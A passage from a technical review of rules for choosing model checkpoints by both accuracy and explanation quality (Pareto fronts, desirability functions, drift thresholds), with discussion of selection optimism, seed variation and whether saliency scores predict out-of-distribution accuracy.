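Any floor also creates a sharp cut-off, so a checkpoint just below it loses however good its explanations are. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025), in *Tuning for Trustworthiness*, use a more gradual method called a desirability function. For each criterion, the user sets a minimum acceptable value $A$ and a value $B$ above which further improvement doesn't matter. A score $y$ then becomes

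$$d(y)=\begin{cases}0 & y<A\\[2pt] \left(\dfrac{y-A}{B-A}\right)^{s} & A\le y\le B\\[4pt] 1 & y>B,\end{cases}$$

where $s$ controls how quickly desirability rises. The overall score is the geometric mean, $D=\sqrt{d(a_t)\,d(q_t)}$, so a checkpoint that fails either minimum scores zero.

Suppose the limits are 0.70 and 0.80 for accuracy, 0.55 and 0.70 for explanation quality, and $s=1$. Epoch 3 scores 0 because it only just reaches the minimum accuracy, epoch 4 scores 0.55 and epoch 5 scores 0.53. Because the limits don't depend on the run, extra early epochs can't change the result, but the user has to choose four limits instead of one tolerance. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein used the method to compare networks with different settings, not epochs of one run, and their second criterion was agreement between explainers.

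### The Pareto front

The Pareto front discards only the checkpoints that are clearly worse than another one. Checkpoint $t$ dominates checkpoint $s$ if

$$a_t\ge a_s\quad\text{and}\quad q_t\ge q_s,$$

with at least one of the two strictly greater. The front contains every checkpoint that no other checkpoint dominates. In the invented run, epoch 3 dominates epochs 1 and 2. Epochs 3, 4 and 5 remain, because each step from one to the next improves accuracy and worsens the explanations. Rescaling either criterion doesn't change this result.

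The front is useful when someone can examine the remaining checkpoints or when users have different priorities. It doesn't determine the final choice. If accuracy rises and explanation quality falls at every epoch, every checkpoint is on the front and none is eliminated. Some checkpoints may also remain on the front only because of random error.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used Pareto fronts to compare ways of training image classifiers to focus on annotated objects. They trained each configuration with three different weights on the explanation loss. They scored every checkpoint on validation images by its F1 score, which measures classification, and by two measures of localisation: the share of positive attribution inside the annotated boxes, and the overlap between the boxes and the highlighted region.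 For each configuration, they pooled the checkpoints from all epochs and weights, kept those on the Pareto front, and evaluated them on the test set. They say the right balance between the criteria depends on the user.

Comparing entire fronts can sometimes show that one training method is better however the user weighs accuracy against explanation quality. Researchers still have to decide what they mean by explanation quality, because the best method can depend on the measure. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, a loss based on the share of attribution inside the boxes gave the best front when they measured explanations by that share. When they measured explanations by overlap, a loss that rewards maps for filling the whole box was better, with few exceptions.

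For some networks, there was no need to compromise between localisation and classification. In one configuration, training on the boxes raised the share of attribution inside them by 7.2 points and the F1 score by 1.4 points over the baseline. More often, classification got somewhat worse as localisation improved.

The front can also include checkpoints that no weighted sum would select. If epoch 4 had an explanation quality of 0.625 instead of 0.64, it would still be on the front, since its explanations would be better than epoch 5's and its accuracy higher than epoch 3's. But it would have a higher weighted sum than epoch 3 only if the weight on accuracy were above 0.41, and a higher one than epoch 5 only if that weight were below 0.33, so no weight would select it. An accuracy floor of 0.74 still would.

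Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, addressed this problem when they adapted CLIP to new tasks with only a few labelled images per class and no validation set. As training continued, accuracy on the training images rose, but accuracy on related images from the web fell. The training images alone would have selected the last checkpoint, and the web images alone would have selected the original model without any adaptation. They therefore chose the checkpoint with the highest harmonic mean of the two accuracies, after subtracting the lowest value of each in the run. Applied to accuracy and explanation quality, their score is

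$$H_t=\frac{2\,\Delta a_t\,\Delta q_t}{\Delta a_t+\Delta q_t},\qquad \Delta a_t=a_t-\min_s a_s,\quad \Delta q_t=q_t-\min_s q_s .$$

They prove that the checkpoint with the highest harmonic mean is always on the front. A harmonic mean can pick some points that a weighted sum misses. In the invented run, however, the harmonic mean picks epoch 3 with the subtraction and epoch 4 without it. The lowest values come from epoch 1, so the choice again depends on a checkpoint that nobody would use.

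Another option is to keep the entire front. Diakogiannis, Waldner and Caccetta (2020), in *Looking for change?*, trained networks to detect building changes in pairs of aerial photographs. Two validation measures were best at different epochs, so they averaged the outputs of all the checkpoints on the front. The same could work for explanations, since the input gradient of an averaged output is the average of the checkpoints' gradients, and likewise for integrated gradients with a shared baseline. Averaging might also cancel some of the noise in individual attributions. But every prediction would require running several networks, and the explanation would no longer describe a single checkpoint.

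### Low explanation drift

The last rule chooses a checkpoint whose explanations have stopped changing, without measuring whether they are good. If $D_t$ is the explanation drift from epoch $t-1$ to epoch $t$, a simple version keeps the checkpoint

$$t^*=\min\{t: D_t,\,D_{t+1},\dots,D_{t+w-1}\le\tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set before training and $w$ is the number of epochs for which drift has to stay low. The rule needs neither annotations nor deletion tests. It may suit a product that receives regular updates, because users could be confused if the explanation for the same case kept changing.

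*Reasoning Stabilization Point* recommends choosing a checkpoint from the stable period. But in five-epoch runs like the paper's, its median threshold gives epoch 3 whenever drift falls steadily. Epoch 3 also has the best explanations in the invented run, but that is a coincidence.

The paper suggests that stopping at this point could preserve accuracy on unfamiliar data, but its experiments don't test this. In its runs with planted marker words, the rule would have selected a checkpoint whose explanations had settled on a shortcut.

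A checkpoint might also pass the drift test with one explainer and fail it with another. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compares the explanations of three image classifiers at epochs 8 and 19, using only cases that the networks classified correctly. The network with the most stable explanations differed depending on the attribution method.

A low-drift rule could also stop training too early under a schedule like the one in that study. For the first ten epochs, the researchers trained only the new final layers, and the area under the ROC curve levelled off at 0.971 to 0.974 by epoch 8. They then trained some of the earlier layers too, and the area reached at least 0.991 by epoch 19. Attributions could easily settle during the first phase, when most of the network is fixed, and the rule would then stop training before the second phase began. An accuracy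 floor based on the whole run, with a tolerance of one point, would exclude such a checkpoint. It is therefore safer to apply the drift rule only to checkpoints that already meet the floor.

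## How can one tell whether the chosen checkpoint is really better?

Every rule for choosing a checkpoint compares scores that contain random error, so the winning score is usually too high. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the highest measured accuracy will be about 82.2%. This bias is called selection optimism. It is smaller in real runs because checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, but it can still account for most of an apparent gain.

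### How much of the apparent gain is luck?

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measured selection optimism in 75 fine-tuning runs with 1,038 checkpoints. The language models had 1.7 to 14 billion weights and were trained on mathematics or commonsense questions. For each run, the researchers split the test questions in half at random, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. They then swapped the halves, and repeated the procedure for 200 random splits.

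The selected checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher than the final one on the questions used to choose it, but only 0.05 points higher on the other questions, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34.

In the same study, the checkpoint that scored best on all the test questions led the final checkpoint by 0.97 points. When the choice used only half the questions, the lead was 1.33 points. This is also close to what one would expect if luck produced nearly all of the lead, since halving the number of questions multiplies random error by $\sqrt2$, and $0.97\times\sqrt2\approx1.37$.

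Adding explanation quality as a second criterion can make the problem worse, especially if its scores are noisier than accuracy, for example because only a few images have annotations. Suppose that $T$ checkpoints are equally good on both criteria and that a researcher picks the one with the highest weighted sum, with weight $\alpha$ on accuracy. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_q$, the winner's explanation score is too high by an average of

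$$c_T\,\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2\sigma_a^2+(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_q^2}},$$

where $c_T$ is the average maximum of $T$ standard normal variables. With ten checkpoints ($c_T\approx1.54$), equal weights, and errors of one point for accuracy and three for explanations, the winner's explanation score is 4.4 points too high and its accuracy 0.5 points too high. The researcher would seem to have found much better explanations at no cost. If the checkpoints differed in true accuracy, the same noise could also lead to a less accurate one.

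Researchers add to the optimistic bias when they try several selection rules and report the one that worked best. Two explainers, two quality measures and eleven weights already give 44 rules.

### Separate data for choosing and reporting

The most important check is to measure both accuracy and explanation quality on test data that was not used to choose the checkpoint. The annotated images should be split in the same way, and any thresholds for turning saliency maps into boxes should be set without the test data. Related examples should stay on the same side of the split. Chang and colleagues had several versions of some mathematics questions, so they kept all versions of a question on the same side. For medical images, all the images of a patient would stay together.

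The comparison also needs a baseline. The most accurate checkpoint is an obvious one, and the final checkpoint is another, because keeping it requires no validation data. Chang and colleagues used separate validation questions to test three selection rules against the final checkpoint. The first picked the checkpoint with the most correct answers, and the second picked the one with the lowest validation loss. The third picked the checkpoint that most often agreed with the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The table shows each rule's difference in test accuracy from the final checkpoint, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

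| Rule | Mathematics, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

No selection rule clearly beat using the final checkpoint, and choosing by validation loss did worse. When checkpoints were chosen by how many validation questions they answered correctly, increasing the number of mathematics questions from 32 to about 300 raised test accuracy by 0.32 points. These were short fine-tuning runs, and the final checkpoint would be a weaker baseline in a run long enough to overfit badly. The study didn't measure explanations.

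### Several random seeds

Retraining the network with a different random seed changes its starting weights and the order of its training examples. A selection rule that works should lead to a better checkpoint in most such runs, though not necessarily at the same epoch.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, show how much attributions can change between seeds. They trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNette, all with a validation accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%, and computed a saliency map of every validation image with each network. If $\mu$ is the average of the 30 maps and $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation at each pixel, the signal-to-noise ratio is

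$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}.$$

Here noise means disagreement between networks, whereas in the genomic studies it meant high scores on irrelevant letters. The table gives the average ratio for three architectures.

| Explainer | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| Input gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
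| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

For most explainers, the variation between networks was larger than the average map. On one photograph of a golf ball, the input gradients of some networks highlighted almost entirely different areas. Starting every network from the same weights raised the input gradient's ratio of average map to variation only from 0.69 to 0.83, so randomness during training matters too.

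Part of Grad-CAM's large apparent advantage in consistency may come from the measure, because its maps normally have no negative values and so can't cancel when averaged. Even maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.73.

Two equally accurate networks may rely on different features, so their maps can differ without either being wrong. But anyone who uses a map to learn about the world, for example to find out which tissue features predict a disease, needs results that don't depend on the seed. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of tens of networks. Averaging 30 maps raises the ratio about 5.5-fold.

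Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) found similar variation in biological data in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*. Their networks used measurements of proteins, lipids and other small molecules to tell influenza-infected lung cells from uninfected ones, or to tell several virus strains apart. They trained each network ten times and ranked the molecules by SHAP score. Even the molecules with the best average ranks sometimes fell from the top 1% to the middle. Others usually ranked near the bottom but occasionally came near the top, so biologists relying on a single run could have chosen the wrong molecule to study.

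Rankings also depended on the architecture. When Claborne and colleagues added up to 4,000 irrelevant features to one type of data, how much the rankings of the real molecules changed depended on the sizes of the hidden layers. In one comparison, the design with the steadier rankings lost test performance as they added these features, while the other stayed almost perfect, so choosing the more consistent explanations would have meant choosing the worse predictor.

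The selected molecules were still useful for prediction. On the task with several strains, the networks averaged an area under the ROC curve of 0.71 or 0.76, depending on how they combined the types of data. A simpler model using only the top 10% of molecules reached 0.75 and 0.71 respectively. Many molecules probably carry similar information, so different sets can predict equally well. Good predictions from the top-ranked features therefore don't show that the ranking is reliable.

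The natural unit of comparison is the training run. Suppose a researcher applies the same rule to five runs, and the chosen checkpoint's explanation score on test data minus that of the most accurate checkpoint is 3, 1, −1, 2 and 0 points. The average gain is one point, but with only five runs the 95% interval is from about −1 to 3.

### Confidence intervals on the difference

As with the accuracy floor, the uncertainty depends on the images that only one of the two checkpoints gets right. If checkpoint A alone is right on $b$ of $n$ images and checkpoint B alone on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $d=(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

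$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-d^2\right)} .$$

The table applies this to a one-point difference when exactly one checkpoint is right on 11% of the images.

| Validation images | Only A right | Only B right | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 3.3 | −5.5 to 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.35 to 1.65 |

With 100 images, the lead is a single image, which is almost no evidence that checkpoint A is better. With 10,000 images, checkpoint A is very likely better. Treating the two accuracies as independent would ignore how often the checkpoints agree. At accuracies of about 80%, it would give a standard error of 0.56 points for 10,000 images, and the confidence interval for the lead would include zero.

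These intervals are valid only if the researcher picked the two checkpoints without using these images. If A is the best of 50 checkpoints on the same images, its lead is biased upward because selecting the highest score favors chance success, and the formula does not correct for this bias.

Explanation scores are rarely binary, so a bootstrap is easier. The researcher first computes the difference between the two checkpoints' scores on each image. They then draw a sample of images with replacement and average the differences for that sample, repeating this step thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form a 95% confidence interval for the mean difference.

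Resampling images shows how much the result depends on the test set, but not how much it depends on the training run. Chang and colleagues therefore resampled whole training set-ups, keeping the seeds of each set-up together. In an extra experiment with 12 runs, checkpoints chosen by correct answers beat the final ones by 0.35 points. The interval was −0.06 to 0.76 when they resampled the test questions and −0.36 to 1.34 when they resampled the set-ups. The wider interval is the relevant one for using the rule on a new model.

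### Other explainers, other measures and random attributions

A checkpoint chosen for its Grad-CAM maps should also have better maps with an explainer that wasn't used to choose it. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) show why in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained a text classifier on film reviews with an added loss that trained its top-layer attention to match the words people had marked as evidence. The attention's AUC against those words rose from 0.356 to 0.786. With four of the five other explainers, the AUC changed by no more than 0.003, and with the fifth, it rose only from 0.590 to 0.645. The classifier had mostly learned to produce the right attention weights without relying more on the marked words. Choosing among checkpoints is a much weaker form of optimisation than training, but it also favours whatever raises the score under the chosen explainer.

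A second measure of explanation quality can reveal whether one property improved while another got worse. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained networks to answer questions about images, such as what colour an object is, using annotations of the relevant objects. Rewarding agreement between attributions and annotations raised plausibility, measured as a rank correlation, from 0.288 to 0.372. But removing the highest-scored objects then lowered the network's confidence by 0.35 instead of 0.48, so faithfulness got worse on that measure.

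The measures may also need to agree on the same example. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) point out that a network that ignores the image will keep its answer when only the relevant objects remain, which looks like a good result. They therefore count an answer as well grounded only if it also changes when only the irrelevant objects remain.

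Finally, the researcher should score random attributions at both checkpoints, because the chosen checkpoint may simply react more strongly to missing pixels. For plausibility, a stricter baseline assigns each image the map of another image from the same checkpoint. These maps are realistically smooth and emphasise the centre as usual, but they contain no information about where the object is in the image being scored.

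Ying and colleagues used a similar control for training. Earlier research had found that some methods for training with human annotations improved accuracy just as much when the annotations were random. With their own method, VisFIS, accuracy on an unfamiliar mix of questions rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with human annotations but fell to 33.3% with random ones, so the content of the annotations must have mattered.

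### Do explanation scores predict accuracy on new kinds of data?

A common argument for better explanations is that a network using the right evidence should cope better with new conditions, such as X-rays from another hospital. If so, an explanation score could help choose between checkpoints with the same validation accuracy. Researchers call data out-of-distribution if they differ systematically from the training data, and in-distribution if they are of the same kind.

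Ying and colleagues tested this idea with question-answering networks. They grouped questions by their opening words and put 80% of each group on one side of a split and 20% on the other, so that the test questions had a different mix of types and likely answers. They computed several scores on in-distribution data. These included the plausibility and faithfulness of attributions, and three behavioural scores for "right for the right reason" performance:

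- accuracy when only the relevant objects are visible
- how rarely the answer changes when irrelevant objects are added
- how unsure the network is when only irrelevant objects are visible

They then used 90 networks to fit a statistical model that predicted out-of-distribution accuracy from these scores, and tested it on ten others. They repeated this 10,000 times. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy for networks trained on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes.

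| Scores used for the prediction | Correlation on held-out networks |
|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.863 |
| Accuracy and explanation scores | 0.861 |
| Accuracy and behavioural scores | 0.852 |
| Accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

Once in-distribution accuracy was known, neither the explanation scores nor the behavioural scores improved the prediction. Adding uninformative variables usually makes predictions a little worse, so the slightly lower correlations don't mean that these scores are harmful. Even on the networks used for fitting, the extra scores raised the correlation only from 0.870 to about 0.875, so overfitting wasn't hiding a large benefit.

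The result may not fully apply to checkpoints from an ordinary training run. The researchers had trained many of these networks to do well on the scores they were testing, and a score is likely to be less informative after training has targeted it. For example, training a network to be unsure about irrelevant objects cut its average confidence on them from 55% to 4%, but raised out-of-distribution accuracy by only 1.5 points.

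Explanation scores were, however, related to whether individual answers were correct. Across about four million predictions, when explanations were highly faithful, about 90% of answers were correct if the explanation was also as plausible as possible, and about 12.5% if it was as implausible as possible. When explanations were unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relation to correctness. Explanation scores might therefore help flag doubtful answers even if they can't rank whole networks.

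Reich, Putze and Schultz found a similar contrast. Across networks, the quality of grounding predicted accuracy poorly, but within each network, accuracy fell more on badly grounded questions when the mix of questions changed. For UpDn, which Ying and colleagues also used, the published ratios of right to wrong answers imply a drop from about 57% to 44% on well-grounded questions and from about 53% to 30% on badly grounded ones. Part of this difference could arise because the two groups contain different questions.

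Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that the usual out-of-distribution tests are partly responsible for the weak link between visual grounding and accuracy. On one such test, built with the same splitting method as in *VisFIS*, UpDn answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but two thirds of those answers were badly grounded. If a network can do well on a test without using the right objects, networks that do use them will gain little accuracy from it.

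They therefore built a test in which the question stays the same but the relevant object changes, for example from a cat to a dog, and the correct answer changes with it. Across nine networks, accuracy on the new test had a correlation of −0.11 with accuracy on the original questions, but 0.92 with the share of well-grounded answers to those questions (both recomputed from the published averages).

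This is the best evidence here that a score other than accuracy can predict performance on new data, but it has clear limits. Much of the correlation comes from the gap between four ordinary networks, which scored 14–21% on the new test, and five others with special training or design, which scored 59–81%. The test was also designed to require grounding. Reich and Schultz measured grounding by removing annotated objects, so their result doesn't show that saliency map quality would predict performance equally well.

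For text, Ferreira and colleagues found that neither in-distribution accuracy nor plausibility predicted how well a sentiment classifier would do on other kinds of review. They trained 15 networks with each method. With ordinary training, the standard deviation of the scores was about half a point on the original data and 4.4 points on a set of longer film reviews. Validation accuracy can't explain much of the variation elsewhere when networks are so close on it, and the leading checkpoints of a run are often just as close. Forcing networks to rely more on the words people had marked lowered performance on the other reviews.

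None of these studies tested whether explanation scores can identify the checkpoint from a single run that will perform best on new data. Until one does, a researcher who needs a network to work at another hospital should test the candidates on labelled images from that hospital. If the researcher uses those images to choose the checkpoint, they need a separate set from the same hospital to measure its accuracy.
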